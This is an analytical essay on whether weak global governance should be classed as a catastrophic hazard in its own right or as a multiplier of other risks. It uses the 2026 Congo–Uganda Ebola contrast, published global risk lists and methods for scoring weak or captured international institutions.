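# Poor global governance as a hazard or as a multiplier of other catastrophic risks

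## What it means to call governance a hazard or a multiplier

Global governance is the body of treaties, international organisations and informal arrangements through which states handle shared problems. The United Nations Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise the use of force, unless one of its five permanent members vetoes the decision. The World Health Organization (WHO) collects reports of outbreaks and can declare an international health emergency, but it cannot force states to respond. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material into weapons. The G20, a group of large economies, has no founding treaty and operates through meetings.

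People who assess catastrophic risks, such as nuclear war or a severe pandemic that could kill a large part of humanity, mostly agree that poor global governance is dangerous, but they disagree about what kind of danger it is. The standalone framing treats it as one more catastrophe with its own probability. The multiplier framing treats it as a factor that scales the probability or severity of the other catastrophes. An Ebola outbreak that began in central Africa in 2026 shows the difficulty of choosing between these framings, because there were two very different responses to the same virus within a few weeks.

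### One virus, two countries

On 5 May 2026 WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in Mongbwalu, a gold-mining town in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where four health workers had died within four days. Ten days later a laboratory in Kinshasa identified Bundibugyo virus, one of the rarer species of Ebola, according to WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026). Genetic sequencing dated the start of the outbreak to February, according to ABC News' *WHO says Congo's Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared* (2026). Some early cases were mistaken for malaria or typhoid, and early tests looked for the more common type of Ebola.

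The response never caught up with the outbreak. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths in Congo by 2 December. Health teams were following up 79 to 84 per cent of known contacts each week, below the target of 95 per cent.

Across the border, a patient died in a Kampala hospital on 14 May and tested positive the next day. According to Gavi's *How Uganda ended its Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak* (2026), officials told the hospital to quarantine everyone who might have met the patient, and an isolation unit was admitting people within six hours. Surveillance teams left for the border districts the same day, and mobile laboratories were running there within 24 hours. Uganda confirmed 20 cases, at least 15 of them imported from Congo. Its outbreak officially ended in August, after 42 days without a new case, according to WHO Regional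 Office for Africa's *Uganda ends Ebola outbreak following completion of 42-day countdown* (2026).

That success may not be clear-cut. Cases later appeared in Kenya and Nigeria, and *Uganda’s Ebola puzzle crosses borders* (Musoke, 2026) reported conflicting accounts of where those patients had travelled and new doubts about Uganda's assurances. Still, Kenya and Nigeria contained their cases too. By early December the virus was still spreading only in Congo, according to Xinhua's *Ebola outbreak tops 12,500 cases as response sees mixed progress* (2026).

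Ebola killed more than 6,000 people in Congo, but the virus also reached Kampala, so its presence alone does not explain the death toll. Gambino and Nabunya (2026), in *Trump Gutted USAID. Congo Pays the Price in an Ebola Epidemic*, attribute the toll to the lack of an effective vaccine, poor health infrastructure, conflict and cuts in foreign aid. Scientists identified the virus in 2007, but according to Jimenez and Nsofor (2026), in *We Knew About the Bundibugyo Ebola Virus for 20 Years*, no vaccine existed because nobody had paid for one.

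In *DRC's Ebola Lessons* (2026), Mukesh Kapila, a columnist on global health, tries to work out how much each cause contributed and concludes that the public data do not allow it. One study of the 2018–19 epidemic in the same region found that conflict had badly disrupted the response, while another found no significant short-term link between violence and the rate of spread. The closest figure he could find was for a different disease, an estimate that conflict accounted for 12 per cent of cholera outbreaks in Congo. Kapila suspects that conflict and broken clinics cannot explain the whole failure and that missed signals, including at WHO, explain some of the rest. He may be right, but even if conflict and broken clinics leave part of the failure unexplained, that is only weak evidence that missed signals contributed.

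Better data would not fully settle how many deaths to attribute to each cause. Suppose that an outbreak of this size needs a virus, a late alert and an underfunded clinic all at once. Because the causes work together, removing any one of them would prevent most of the deaths. Most of the deaths can therefore be attributed to each cause, and the shares add up to far more than the total.

Comparing Uganda with Congo reveals very little about WHO's effect, because both countries belong to it and both lacked a vaccine. They differed in their national response, in conflict, and in the months of unnoticed spread on the Congolese side. Any effect of global institutions has to lie in what the two countries shared, such as the missing vaccine, or in the weeks before 15 May. Once the laboratory result was in, WHO moved quickly. It declared an international emergency two days later, and Health Policy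 Watch reported that the WHO Director-General had never before done so without first convening the expert committee. Any failure of the international alert system would have come earlier, in detecting the outbreak.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

*Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a briefing for the UN's disaster-reduction office, defines the terms that disaster researchers usually use to analyze such a case. A hazard is a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury or other damage. Exposure is the presence of people and assets where the hazard can reach them. Vulnerability is the physical, social or economic conditions that make them more susceptible to its effects. In Congo, the hazard was the virus. The exposed were the people it could reach, beginning with miners' families and nurses. The vulnerabilities were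 a shortage of protective gear in clinics, a strike by health workers over missing pay, and the lack of a vaccine.

On this view, risk comes from hazard, exposure and vulnerability together. A violent earthquake does little harm under an empty desert, while under a city the harm depends largely on whether the buildings collapse.

Stauffer and colleagues observe that the literature on global catastrophes concentrates on hazards, and their own exercise also starts with them. They asked experts which of 302 catalogued hazards could escalate to a global scale, and arrived at ten, including pandemics, nuclear agents and international armed conflict. Poor governance is not among the ten, but its absence is weak evidence about governance because the experts were choosing from a catalogue of hazards. The exercise shows how the starting list determines the classification before anyone has argued about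 it.

The Ebola outbreak in Congo was also far smaller than the catastrophes this literature studies. A common, though arbitrary, threshold for a global catastrophe is the death of 10% of humanity. Covid-19 killed about 0.1%, according to figures from Stauffer and colleagues. The Ebola outbreak can illustrate how the parts fit together, but extending the example to a global catastrophe requires separate evidence.

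### Risk factors and security factors

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord draws a related distinction in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risks. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord describes these as human extinction and the other ways in which humanity's entire potential could be permanently lost. An asteroid could cause such a loss directly. Ord uses the term "risk factors" for things that could not, or probably could not, do so directly but make such a loss more likely. He calls conditions that lower existential risk "security factors", and better education might be one.

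Ord's main example is war between great powers. In an interview about the book (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*), he guesses that ruling out any such war for the next hundred years would cut total existential risk by about a tenth, because states would cooperate more on other dangers and build fewer weapons. He puts the total risk for the century at one in six, so a tenth of it is about 1.7 percentage points. By these estimates, great-power war contributes far more to existential risk than all natural risks combined, including asteroids and volcanoes, even though he does not count it as an existential risk itself.

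These numbers are Ord's careful guesses, and he presents them as guesses. The method is more valuable than the numbers because it measures risks and risk factors in the same unit, the amount of risk that would disappear if they did. These amounts overlap, so if war were eliminated first, eliminating another risk or risk factor would remove less risk than it would have alone.

Weak global governance fits Ord's description of a risk factor quite well. Part of the harm he attributes to the threat of war comes from lost cooperation, which international institutions are supposed to provide. But his example shows that the label depends on how much harm counts as a catastrophe. A great-power war would kill enormous numbers of people, so an assessor who sets the threshold at millions of deaths would call it a hazard, while one who counts only extinction and its equivalents would call it a risk factor.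 Two assessors could therefore agree on every fact about governance and still classify it differently.

Almost anything worthwhile can pass for a security factor, and Ord worries that people will use his concept to relabel whatever they already wanted to work on, at the expense of narrower and more neglected problems. That worry applies especially strongly to the goal of improving global governance.

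### When the vulnerability does most of the work

A more radical view comes from Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a reprint of an article from 2018. They import the disaster researchers' scheme into the study of existential risk and write it as a product:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

"Governing Boring Apocalypses" states that "a hazard is what kills us, and a vulnerability is how we die." It defines exposure as the surface where the two meet, which is slightly broader than the UN's definition of exposure as people and assets in harm's way.

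Liu and colleagues argue that a hazard big enough to end civilisation by itself is sufficient for catastrophe but not necessary. Some historians of collapse describe societies that looked stable for a long time and then fell after a modest shock. Civilisations that used to rise and fall separately now form a single system, so a collapse that would once have been regional might spread. An ordinary hazard could therefore cause a catastrophe if the vulnerability were grave. Liu and colleagues suggest that vulnerabilities and exposures may be the most significant contributors to the collapse of complex systems.

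This scheme lists "lack of effective global institutions" as a passive vulnerability, meaning one that exists because nobody built the structure that was needed. It lists perverse incentives and narrow bureaucratic interests as active vulnerabilities, which persist despite existing structures or because of them. This division resembles the distinction between weak and captured institutions, which matters a good deal for measurement. A weak institution lacks the authority, money, information or enforcement to do its job, while a captured one works well enough but serves a particular state, firm or bloc. The scheme's categories are not sharply separated, however, and it lists institutional inertia under exposures.

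The taxonomy is useful for finding things that a list of hazards leaves out. The claim about relative importance is less well supported, because Liu and colleagues offer no estimates for it and the historical collapses they draw on were local. In a more connected world, failures can spread further, but help can also come from further away. Liu and colleagues also concede that vulnerability hardly matters for some very large hazards, such as a physics experiment that destroyed the planet.

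They also concede that a vulnerability cannot become a catastrophe without some trigger, which usually supports the multiplier framing. But they allow the trigger to be very small. If trivial shocks arrive every year, and a sufficiently fragile system would fall to any of them, then the chance of collapse is roughly the chance that the system has become that fragile. An assessor could reasonably list such fragility as a separate risk. The two framings therefore differ less as triggers become smaller and more common.

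### What each framing claims

The case for treating poor global governance as a hazard in its own right is that institutions can do great harm even without a virus or a bomb. A world government that locked humanity into permanent oppression would meet Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe even if nobody died out. Listing governance separately in a risk assessment also has a practical benefit, because someone then has to estimate the risk and defend that estimate the next year. The difficulty is defining what is being estimated. Unlike a pandemic, which has a beginning and an end, poor global governance is a condition the world may already be in, so assessors need to set a threshold before they can say how likely it is.

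Defenders of the multiplier framing can point to Mongbwalu, where the slow alert would have harmed no one without the virus. On this view, weak institutions matter because they fail to stop other hazards, so their importance rises and falls with those hazards. This is probably the more natural reading of most examples, but people often miss that "multiplies" is a mathematical claim that could be false. Bad governance might instead add a fixed amount of risk, or worsen pandemics without making supervolcanic eruptions any more likely.

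Whether governance is treated as a hazard or a multiplier changes the estimate of total risk. An estimate of pandemic risk based on the historical record already includes the effects of the institutions that existed at the time, such as slow alerts. Adding bad governance as a separate hazard then counts some of the same deaths twice. Leaving governance out can make the total too low, because an estimate based on the past assumes that institutions will stay as good as they were.

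Calling poor governance a multiplier rather than a hazard also changes its rank. As a separate hazard, it is ranked by the harm it does directly, which may be small. As a multiplier, it is ranked by the total risk that better governance would remove across every hazard it affects, and it could easily rank above dangers that sound much worse. Readers of the lists that the World Economic Forum and the Global Challenges Foundation publish need to know which of these quantities the rankings use.

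The classification also affects who is responsible for acting. If poor governance is listed as a separate hazard, responsibility would most likely fall to diplomats and people who want to reform the United Nations. If it is treated as a multiplier, responsibility is spread across health ministries, arms-control negotiators and everyone else who manages a particular hazard, and work shared that widely can easily be left undone. Kapila raised a similar question when he wondered how much of the blame for Congo's outbreak belonged to Geneva and how much to Congo itself.

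Deciding whether poor governance is a hazard or a multiplier takes several steps, which must be done in order. An assessor should begin with how existing lists have classified governance, then decide what counts as a weak or captured institution and how to measure one. The next step is to draw a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, which shows where double counting could occur. The assessor should only then test whether governance multiplies other risks and, separately, look for harm it causes by itself. Arms control and pandemic response come after that, because they have a record from which to estimate the size of the effect. AI has much less of one, so it is better to assess it after making those estimates, and to set priorities last.

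## How published risk lists have classified governance

Most published lists of global risks mix events with conditions. A list may include both earthquakes and corruption, with the same experts rating both. One way to audit such a list is to imagine each entry occurring without any of the others. An entry is a hazard if a great many people would still die or suffer, and a risk factor if almost all the harm disappears. A risk factor's place on the list depends on how it affects the other entries.

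An earthquake passes this test because collapsing buildings kill people whether or not there is also a financial crisis. Corruption mostly fails it, because although stealing public money does some direct harm, the large-scale harm comes when the state can no longer keep order or run hospitals, and many lists count fragile states separately. An assessor should split any entry that is partly a hazard and partly a risk factor.

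Whether a harm counts as direct or indirect depends on what else is on the list. A war that destroys harvests kills people through hunger, and those deaths count as indirect harm only if the list also includes famine. The audit therefore applies only to one particular list, and is mainly useful for finding deaths that could be counted twice.

### Set apart but still on the list

The World Economic Forum surveyed 580 experts for its 2011 list. They rated 37 risks over the following ten years for likelihood, impact and connections with one another (*New Report Warns Current Global Governance Systems Lack Capacity*, World Economic Forum, 2011).

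The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2011, Sixth Edition* (2011) singles out two of its 37 risks, economic disparity and global governance failures, as "cross-cutting" because they influence the development of many other risks and weaken the capacity to respond. In the Forum's *Q&A with the authors of Global Risks 2011* (2011), co-editor Kristel Van der Elst explained that economic disparity raises the likelihood and impact of other risks. Her explanation almost exactly matches the multiplier framing, but the survey had asked people to rate economic disparity and governance failures in the same way as floods.

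This makes the governance rating hard to interpret. The Forum defined global governance failures as "weak or inadequate global institutions, agreements or networks", and it thought the world already had them. Its examples were the stalled Doha round of trade talks and the Copenhagen climate conference, which had ended without an international agreement. One respondent might have rated the chance that institutions would stay weak, which was close to certain, while another rated the chance of a dramatic breakdown, and the average of those answers would mean very little. The Forum's definition of a global risk also required uncertainty about how and when it would occur, which suits a pandemic much better than a condition that already exists.

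The list also had separate entries for ocean governance and regulatory failures. Ocean governance is largely a part of global governance, so a respondent who worried about fishing treaties could rate the same worry twice. This matters little if the ratings are only used to start a discussion, but it would distort any total.

### A twelfth risk without a probability

Four years later, the Global Challenges Foundation, which the investor László Szombatfalvy set up to work on global risks, gave bad governance a more prominent place. Its report, *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015), sorted the risks into four categories. Nuclear war was a current risk, an asteroid impact was an exogenic risk (one whose basic probability is beyond human control), and artificial intelligence was an emerging risk. The fourth category, "global policy risk", contained only Future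 Bad Global Governance.

Every risk on Pamlin and Armstrong's list was supposed to be capable of an "infinite impact", meaning that either all human life ends or civilisation collapses into great suffering and never recovers. They also used a lower "infinite threshold" for damage large enough to start a chain of events that could lead to an infinite impact.

Armstrong, who wrote the chapter on governance, described two kinds of disaster. People could fail to solve a major solvable problem, such as absolute poverty, or actively make things worse, for example by building a global totalitarian state. He accepted that bad policy can aggravate all the other risks, but reserved this entry for problems that arise almost exclusively from bad policy choices.

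Armstrong did not keep to that approach, though it would have been a sensible way to avoid double counting. His diagram of governance disasters includes climate change, and he wrote that the most direct way for a governance disaster to cause mass casualties is a collapse of the world system. Climate change and global system collapse are both also among the twelve risks.

A global dictatorship would harm people directly, whereas a failure to solve problems does most of its catastrophic harm through the problems themselves, the largest of which already have their own entries. Poverty is an exception, since it harms people directly and is not one of the twelve listed risks. Armstrong argued that it belongs in the governance entry because, on many ethical views, neglect is as bad as active harm, so a world order that did nothing to help people flourish would be nearly as bad as one that held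 them back. He may be right about the ethics, but the entry then covers every failure to do good. About two billion people lived in poverty when he and Pamlin were writing, so by that standard the future disaster would already have happened.

Pamlin and Armstrong defined a collapse of civilisation as a drastic fall in population and in social complexity. A stable dictatorship might cause neither, but Ord's broader definition of an existential catastrophe would include it.

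Pamlin and Armstrong estimated a probability over the next hundred years for most of the other risks. They put nuclear war at 5% for the infinite threshold and 0.005% for an infinite impact. For bad governance, they listed both figures as "not available". They gave good reasons for caution. Long-term political forecasts are unreliable, especially where people hold strong values. There is very little relevant data, and it is unclear how to rank a global dictatorship against billions of deaths.

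But they did estimate the probability of "unknown consequences", meaning dangers nobody has thought of yet, at 5% for the threshold and 0.1% for an infinite impact. They conceded that no data exist for that category either, so missing data cannot fully explain why they gave no estimate for governance. A more likely explanation is that they had not decided what would count as the event. In the chapter on probabilities, they say that establishing a failed global system would take something extraordinary, because nations protect their sovereignty at almost any cost. That is a reasonable point about world government, but it has no bearing on whether states will fail to end poverty.

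### The rule that excluded population growth

Pamlin and Armstrong left a risk off their list if its impact was limited, if nothing useful could be done about it, or if other entries already covered it. They excluded population growth for the last reason. They wrote that it matters for climate change and ecological collapse but has no direct large-scale impacts, and they discussed it instead in a chapter on underlying trends.

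Their account of how the twelve risks affect one another describes governance in much the same way. Governance disasters worsen climate change through a lack of coordination, make nuclear war more likely by stoking conflict, and worsen global system collapse by weakening the response. If they had applied their rule consistently, they would have listed the failure to solve problems among the underlying trends, where population growth and poverty already appeared, and only global dictatorship would have stayed on the list of risks, under a narrower name.

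Governance affects all the other risks on the list, while population growth affects only some of them. That is a good reason to give governance its own chapter, but it does not make governance a hazard. People's ability to improve governance is a weaker reason. Pamlin and Armstrong thought people could influence population too, since they called for a long-term strategy to keep it at a sustainable level.

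A narrower entry would also have been easier to estimate, because it would have posed a question with a definite answer. One example is whether a single dictatorship will rule the world by 2115, though that is still very hard to forecast.

### From an entry to an explanation

Both organisations now handle governance differently. In the survey for the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, 18% of respondents chose geoeconomic confrontation, such as the use of tariffs and sanctions, as the most likely source of a global crisis that year, and 14% chose armed conflict involving states. None of the ten risks that respondents ranked highest for the next two years is a failure of global institutions.

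In its analysis, the World Economic Forum describes geoeconomic confrontation as both a cause and a consequence of weaker multilateral institutions, through which many states act together. Governments are more willing to take hostile action on trade when they believe the rules are failing, because they have less to lose, and each hostile act weakens the rules further. Meanwhile, climate change, pandemics and organised crime all become harder to manage.

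This improves on the 2011 entry because it describes a mechanism that someone could check. The Forum's best evidence concerns the World Trade Organization, where governments now file roughly a third as many disputes as they did before its appeals body stopped working in 2019. The Forum takes this as a sign that governments are losing faith in the legal framework for trade. Governments may also be filing fewer disputes because the losing side can now avoid a final ruling by appealing to a body that cannot hear the appeal. In that case, the decline is due more to the broken appeals body than to a loss of faith.

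The Global Challenges Foundation similarly dropped bad governance from its list of risks. Its *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) covers climate change, biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decision-making and near-Earth asteroids, but the foundation reports that the contributors all agree on the need to improve global governance. In the conclusion, *A system under stress*, Mineur, Möller-Loswick and Olin-Pape trace most of the dangers to the same problems, including ineffective governance, weak accountability and poor coordination between states.

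The shorter list does better in the audit, though not perfectly. Military AI could kill people directly, but one of the worst outcomes the contributors describe is accidental nuclear escalation, in which weapons of mass destruction would cause the harm.

Mineur and colleagues also compare how states handle two hazards. States coordinate a response when an asteroid has more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. They have no comparable arrangement for the collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of ocean currents that carries heat northwards, although Mineur and colleagues consider that risk far higher. The quality of global governance therefore varies by hazard, and a single entry for it would hide this variation. Better institutions might not fully close this gap, because part of it may come from the difficulty of the problem rather than weak governance. Hardly anyone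 loses money when a space agency tracks an asteroid, whereas protecting the ocean currents means burning less fossil fuel.

The contributors' agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the foundation that published the collection exists to promote better global governance. Ord's worry about relabelling applies here, although the foundation is open about its aim.

### State capacity beside nuclear weapons

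Two lists from the autumn of 2026 show how much a list's purpose affects its results. In November the journal *One Earth* published a horizon scan led by Giuseppe Dal Prá of the Odyssean Institute and William Sutherland of Cambridge. In a horizon scan, experts look for emerging or neglected issues. According to Cremades (2026), one of the scan's 30 authors, the group carried it out in 2024 and ranked 15 issues by expert score. The integration of AI into nuclear weapons systems came first and "state capacity deficits" second, ahead of cascading failures in the global food system.

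The scan defines a global catastrophic risk as, roughly, something that could kill a quarter of humanity or severely disrupt the systems people depend on. Its 15 issues are contributors to such risks and need not harm anyone directly. The scan therefore avoids the 2015 list's mistake of treating a weak state as an event like a war. State capacity ranks second among the contributors, but that does not make it the second-largest danger facing humanity. Nuclear war and pandemics are missing from the ranking because the group was looking for what contributes to them.

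AI in nuclear weapons systems would harm people mainly through a nuclear war, but the list has no entry for nuclear war, so a search for overlap within the list would miss the connection. An assessor has to add the missing hazards before using the ranking. The definition of catastrophe also includes severe disruption of governance, so a collapse of government could be both a contributor to a catastrophe and a catastrophe itself.

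According to Cremades, nearly all of the issues involve institutions, and weak institutions "make every other risk worse". The second claim is harder to accept. States with more capacity could feed people after a harvest failure or protect them from extreme heat, but the seventh issue on the list is "supercharged surveillance states", and a government needs considerable capacity to watch everyone. Armstrong raised the same problem in 2015, when he wrote that global coordination is essential for building either a good or a bad system of global governance.

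State capacity is also mainly a property of national governments, as the contrast between Uganda and Congo showed. Its high rank therefore supports the idea that institutions matter, but we can learn little from it about global institutions.

The second list came from the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, which published its findings in October. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) names the list's 17 threats, which include nuclear conflict, malicious AI, pandemics, obesity, smoking, income inequality, low educational attainment and a collapse of international aid funding for health. Natalia Kanem, who co-chaired the commission, called its definition of a threat "deliberately inclusive" (Anderson, 2026, *Is The World Ending?*). The definition covers the largest causes of future ill health that policy can still change.

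The commission measured harm in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. Covid-19 caused about 500 million DALYs. Each of the 17 threats had to reach a billion by 2100, although accounts of the threshold differ. Kanem described it as the loss expected in the commission's main forecast, while Dockrill describes it, for 15 of the threats, as the loss that could be avoided.

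The commission calculated the avoidable loss from each threat by modelling a best and a worst plausible future and taking the difference between them. Obesity had the largest avoidable loss, at 23.1 billion DALYs, followed by low educational attainment and income inequality.

Those two would fail the audit on most lists, because poor schooling kills people indirectly, through smoking, high blood pressure and other causes, several of which are also among the 17. The commission could include threats that are not hazards because, like Ord, it asked how much harm would disappear if things went better, which can be asked equally well of a war and of poor schooling. It calculated each threat separately, so the results overlap and should not be added up. Of these lists, this one has the soundest method for comparing hazards with risk factors.

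The commission's numbers still need careful interpretation, because the difference between the best and worst futures depends on how far apart the modellers set them. Part of the benefit of education comes from slower population growth, since a smaller population loses fewer years of healthy life even if no individual is healthier. Unlike its projections of heart disease, the commission's estimates of the chance that AI or nuclear war causes human extinction had no historical record to draw on, so they rely on expert opinion and a 2022 forecasting tournament.

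When *The Lancet* announced the commission in December 2022, its scope included "fraying multilateralism", according to Down To Earth's *Lancet Commission will look at factors that will impact population health* (2022). That phrase is not in the final list of 17, where the nearest entry is the collapse of aid funding. Aid cuts are one consequence of weaker cooperation, and they can be measured in dollars. Ease of measurement may explain the change. If so, the absence of treaties, inspections and outbreak alerts from the list is not evidence that they matter less than aid.

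### What a place on a list is worth

Risk lists attract attention. Pamlin and Armstrong published rough probabilities partly because they thought the lack of numbers helped explain the lack of interest, and they hoped others would improve on the estimates. Even "not available" is useful when listed beside eleven other entries, because funders and researchers can see where an estimate is missing.

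A list can also help hold people to account if it keeps the same entries and wording in every edition. If the Forum had asked about governance failures in the same way every year since 2011, readers could at least see whether experts had become more worried. Moving governance into the analysis probably improved the Forum's reasoning, but it made the trend harder to follow. The Lancet Commission recommends a permanent monitor to track and update its threats, which would avoid this problem for health.

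Risk lists are poor evidence that weak governance causes other risks. The World Economic Forum's 2011 survey recorded perceptions, so a strong link between governance failures and another risk means that respondents thought the two were connected. The Forum observed that divergent interests and conflicting incentives make better governance both more necessary and harder to achieve. If divergent interests also lead to conflict, weak institutions and conflict will tend to appear together even where stronger institutions would have prevented very little of it.

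To solve this, researchers would need cases where institutions changed while the underlying interests stayed much the same. Asking more experts would not help, because they would all be looking at the same world, in which the two go together. Researchers would also have to agree on how to tell that an institution had become weaker. The Forum used the phrase "weak or inadequate", so each of its 580 respondents had to decide that alone.

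## Defining and measuring weak or captured institutions

Modeling poor governance requires a variable with stated levels and a rule for assigning an institution to one of them. The World Economic Forum's "weak or inadequate" is too vague for this. The variable also has to distinguish several situations that "poor" covers, because they affect risk differently and need different remedies.

### Four kinds of poor governance

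A hazard may have no institution to manage it. Where one exists, it may be weak, captured, or strong but pursuing a harmful policy. One way to tell these conditions apart is to ask what would happen if the institution had twice the money and authority.

Solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space, had no institution to strengthen. In *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, a survey written in 2019, Rhodes and Kemp (2024) found a cluster of treaties that might apply to it but almost no binding rules. The treaty that applies most directly covers only military uses. In 2010, the members of the biodiversity convention adopted something close to a moratorium, but it is not binding and the United States is not a member. When no institution exists, the risk depends on what individual states and companies choose to do, and any improvement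 has to start with negotiating an agreement.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons, had a support office with three staff in 2019. More money and authority would probably have lowered the risk, though perhaps not by much. A weak institution can be worse than none if governments rely on it too heavily, for example by neglecting their own disease surveillance because they expect an international warning.

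Strengthening a captured institution gives more power to whichever state or bloc controls it. This often increases catastrophic risk, but not always. If a great power used its control of the Security Council to push through sanctions on a country that was building nuclear weapons, capture might lower the risk of nuclear war. An assessor therefore needs to know what the controlling state or bloc wants.

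The structural adjustment programmes of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) may be an example of strong institutions pursuing a harmful policy. These programmes made loans conditional on measures such as spending cuts and privatisation. Rhodes and Kemp, who treat inequality as a driver of catastrophic risk, think the programmes probably worsened it. Economists still disagree about whether they did, but if Rhodes and Kemp are right, a stronger IMF would have done more damage.

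Critics of structural adjustment might reply that this was capture, because rich lenders were setting the terms. It is hard to tell capture from a sincere but mistaken policy by looking at a single decision. As circumstances change, though, a captured institution's decisions should follow the interests of the state that controls it, while a sincerely mistaken institution should apply the same policy to that state's friends and enemies.

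### Scoring an institution by function

Institutions are rarely good or bad at everything, so it is better to score each function separately than to give an institution a single grade. Five functions cover most of what managing a catastrophic risk requires: gathering information, setting rules, verifying that states follow them, enforcing them, and responding to emergencies. An institution could score 0 on a function if nobody is responsible for it, 1 if somebody is responsible but lacks the means to carry it out, 2 if it is carried out with serious gaps, and 3 if it is carried out reliably.

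Applied to the Biological Weapons Convention as it stood in 2019, using mainly the facts that Rhodes and Kemp collected, the scale gives these results:

| Function | The convention in 2019 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Very little capacity to review new science; academies and research institutes help informally | 1 |
| Setting rules | A broad ban that member states agree also covers new technology | 3 |
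| Verifying | No inspections; talks on a verification system failed in the early 2000s | 0 |
| Enforcing | States can complain to the Security Council, where five members have a veto | 1 |
| Responding to emergencies | The office helps to pass on requests for aid and offers of it; health agencies would do most of the work | 1 |

Scoring the convention this way is better than asking whether it is weak, because another scorer who changed any of these scores by a point would have to say which fact justified the change.

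The scores add up to 6 out of 15, but the total is not very informative. A mediocre institution that did a little of everything could get the same total as a strict ban that nobody checks, though the two would fail in different ways. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similarly broad ban, but in 2019 it also had an inspection system and an organisation with about 500 staff and a budget of around €70 million a year. An assessor who scored only the rules would see almost no difference between the two treaties.

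The importance of each function also depends on the hazard. Tracking asteroids requires a lot of information and hardly any enforcement, while verification may matter most for a weapons ban. A model therefore needs separate scores for each hazard.

A low score does not explain why an institution is weak. Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, a policy brief for the United Nations University, distinguishes two reasons. Member states may not want the institution to act, or they may want it to act but it lacks the staff or skills. The convention seems to have both problems. Thirty staff instead of three might have raised its information score to 2, but they could not have inspected laboratories without an agreement that let them in. Anyone who estimates how much risk "better governance" would remove has to say which of these problems they assume is solved.

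### How common is weakness?

Rhodes and Kemp mapped the treaties, organisations and expert networks that deal with eight hazards, from nuclear war to unknown risks, and with two underlying drivers, inequality and ecological collapse. They found that international law covers several of the hazards but usually lacks clear means of enforcement, and that no central body has the power to foresee catastrophic risks or coordinate responses to them.

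Their map also shows that the number of institutions is a poor measure of governance. Asteroids have only a small, simple set of arrangements, mostly run by space agencies and scientists, yet Rhodes and Kemp judged detection and early warning to be reasonably good. One database lists 1,300 environmental agreements among three or more states, but Rhodes and Kemp found that nitrogen and phosphorus pollution were largely neglected. Risks also don't receive attention in proportion to their likelihood. Rhodes and Kemp put supervolcanic eruptions at about one every 17,000 years, far more frequent than catastrophic asteroid impacts, but the world had no standard system of volcano alert levels.

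The map is less useful for measurement. Rhodes and Kemp relied on their own judgement instead of a published scoring rule, and their summary diagram grades gaps by how "significant and pressing" they are. This grade combines the weakness of the institution with the importance of the hazard, which must be kept separate in a model.

Julia Gray, the political scientist who wrote the 2026 policy brief, had earlier tried to count weak institutions by a fixed rule. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) studied 70 international organisations that aimed at free trade among their members, covering 1948 to 2013. She estimated how much trade to expect among the members, given the size of their economies, the distance between them, and whether they shared a border, language or colonial past, and then compared that estimate with their actual trade.

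Gray counted an organisation as alive if it met at least once a year and its members traded at least as much as predicted. It was a zombie if it stayed active but its members traded less than predicted, and dead if the standard yearbook of international organisations listed it as inactive or left it out. Gray classified about 52% as alive, nearly 38% as zombies and about 10% as dead.

These figures are a good reason not to treat a signed charter as proof of a working institution. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African trade body, went without a full meeting for 18 years, yet an earlier dataset recorded it as existing throughout. Gray studied only economic institutions, so the 38% figure does not estimate how many institutions for catastrophic risk are zombies. She noted that some security organisations stay dormant on purpose until they are needed. Her rule can also miss an institution's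 success in a new field. The West African bloc ECOWAS achieved little on trade but later became widely respected for its peacekeeping.

Even the deaths of international organisations are hard to count. *Death of international organizations* reports that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 have died, whereas Gray's 2026 brief describes outright death as very rare over nearly a century. The different periods may explain part of the gap, and the definition of death probably explains some of it too. The body that coordinated Marshall Plan aid in Europe became the OECD in 1961 and took on a new mission. Gray treats this as one organisation changing, but another researcher could count it as one organisation ending and a new one starting.

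In the new brief, Gray drops trade from the measure and classifies an organisation by whether its meetings and outputs are rising, steady or falling compared with its own past. The possible results are life, stagnation, change and decline. She states that none of these shows whether the organisation performs well, which needs separate criteria. This measure is cleaner than her earlier one, but an organisation that has always done very little looks steady, so Gray adds that steady activity at a low level counts as stagnation. Somebody still has to decide what "low" means, and scores for each function could help.

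### Evidence of capture

Capture is harder to observe than weakness, because a captured institution meets, votes and spends money like any other. Researchers have mostly looked for capture by finding moments when a country suddenly becomes useful to a powerful state and checking whether the country gets something in return.

A country elected to one of the ten temporary seats on the Security Council serves for two years and cannot stand for immediate re-election, so the dates when it gains and loses a valuable vote are known in advance. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) compares the aid that developing countries received during their terms with what they received in other years.

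American aid to a country rose by an average of 59% while it was on the UN Security Council. Kuziemko and Werker ranked the years from 1946 to 2001 by how many New York Times articles mentioned the council. In the quietest third, members received essentially no extra American aid, but in the busiest third they received nearly 170% more. Countries start campaigning for a seat years ahead, so they could hardly have timed their terms to coincide with a crisis.

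Vote buying explains the timing of the extra aid better than more innocent explanations do. Aid fell back almost as soon as a country left the council, whereas it should have stayed high if membership had simply drawn attention to the country's poverty. There was also no sign of aid rising before the country's election, as it should have if the country had been growing more influential anyway. The estimates are rough, however. When Kuziemko and Werker took national income into account, which left them with a smaller sample, the increase in the busiest years dropped to about 110%.

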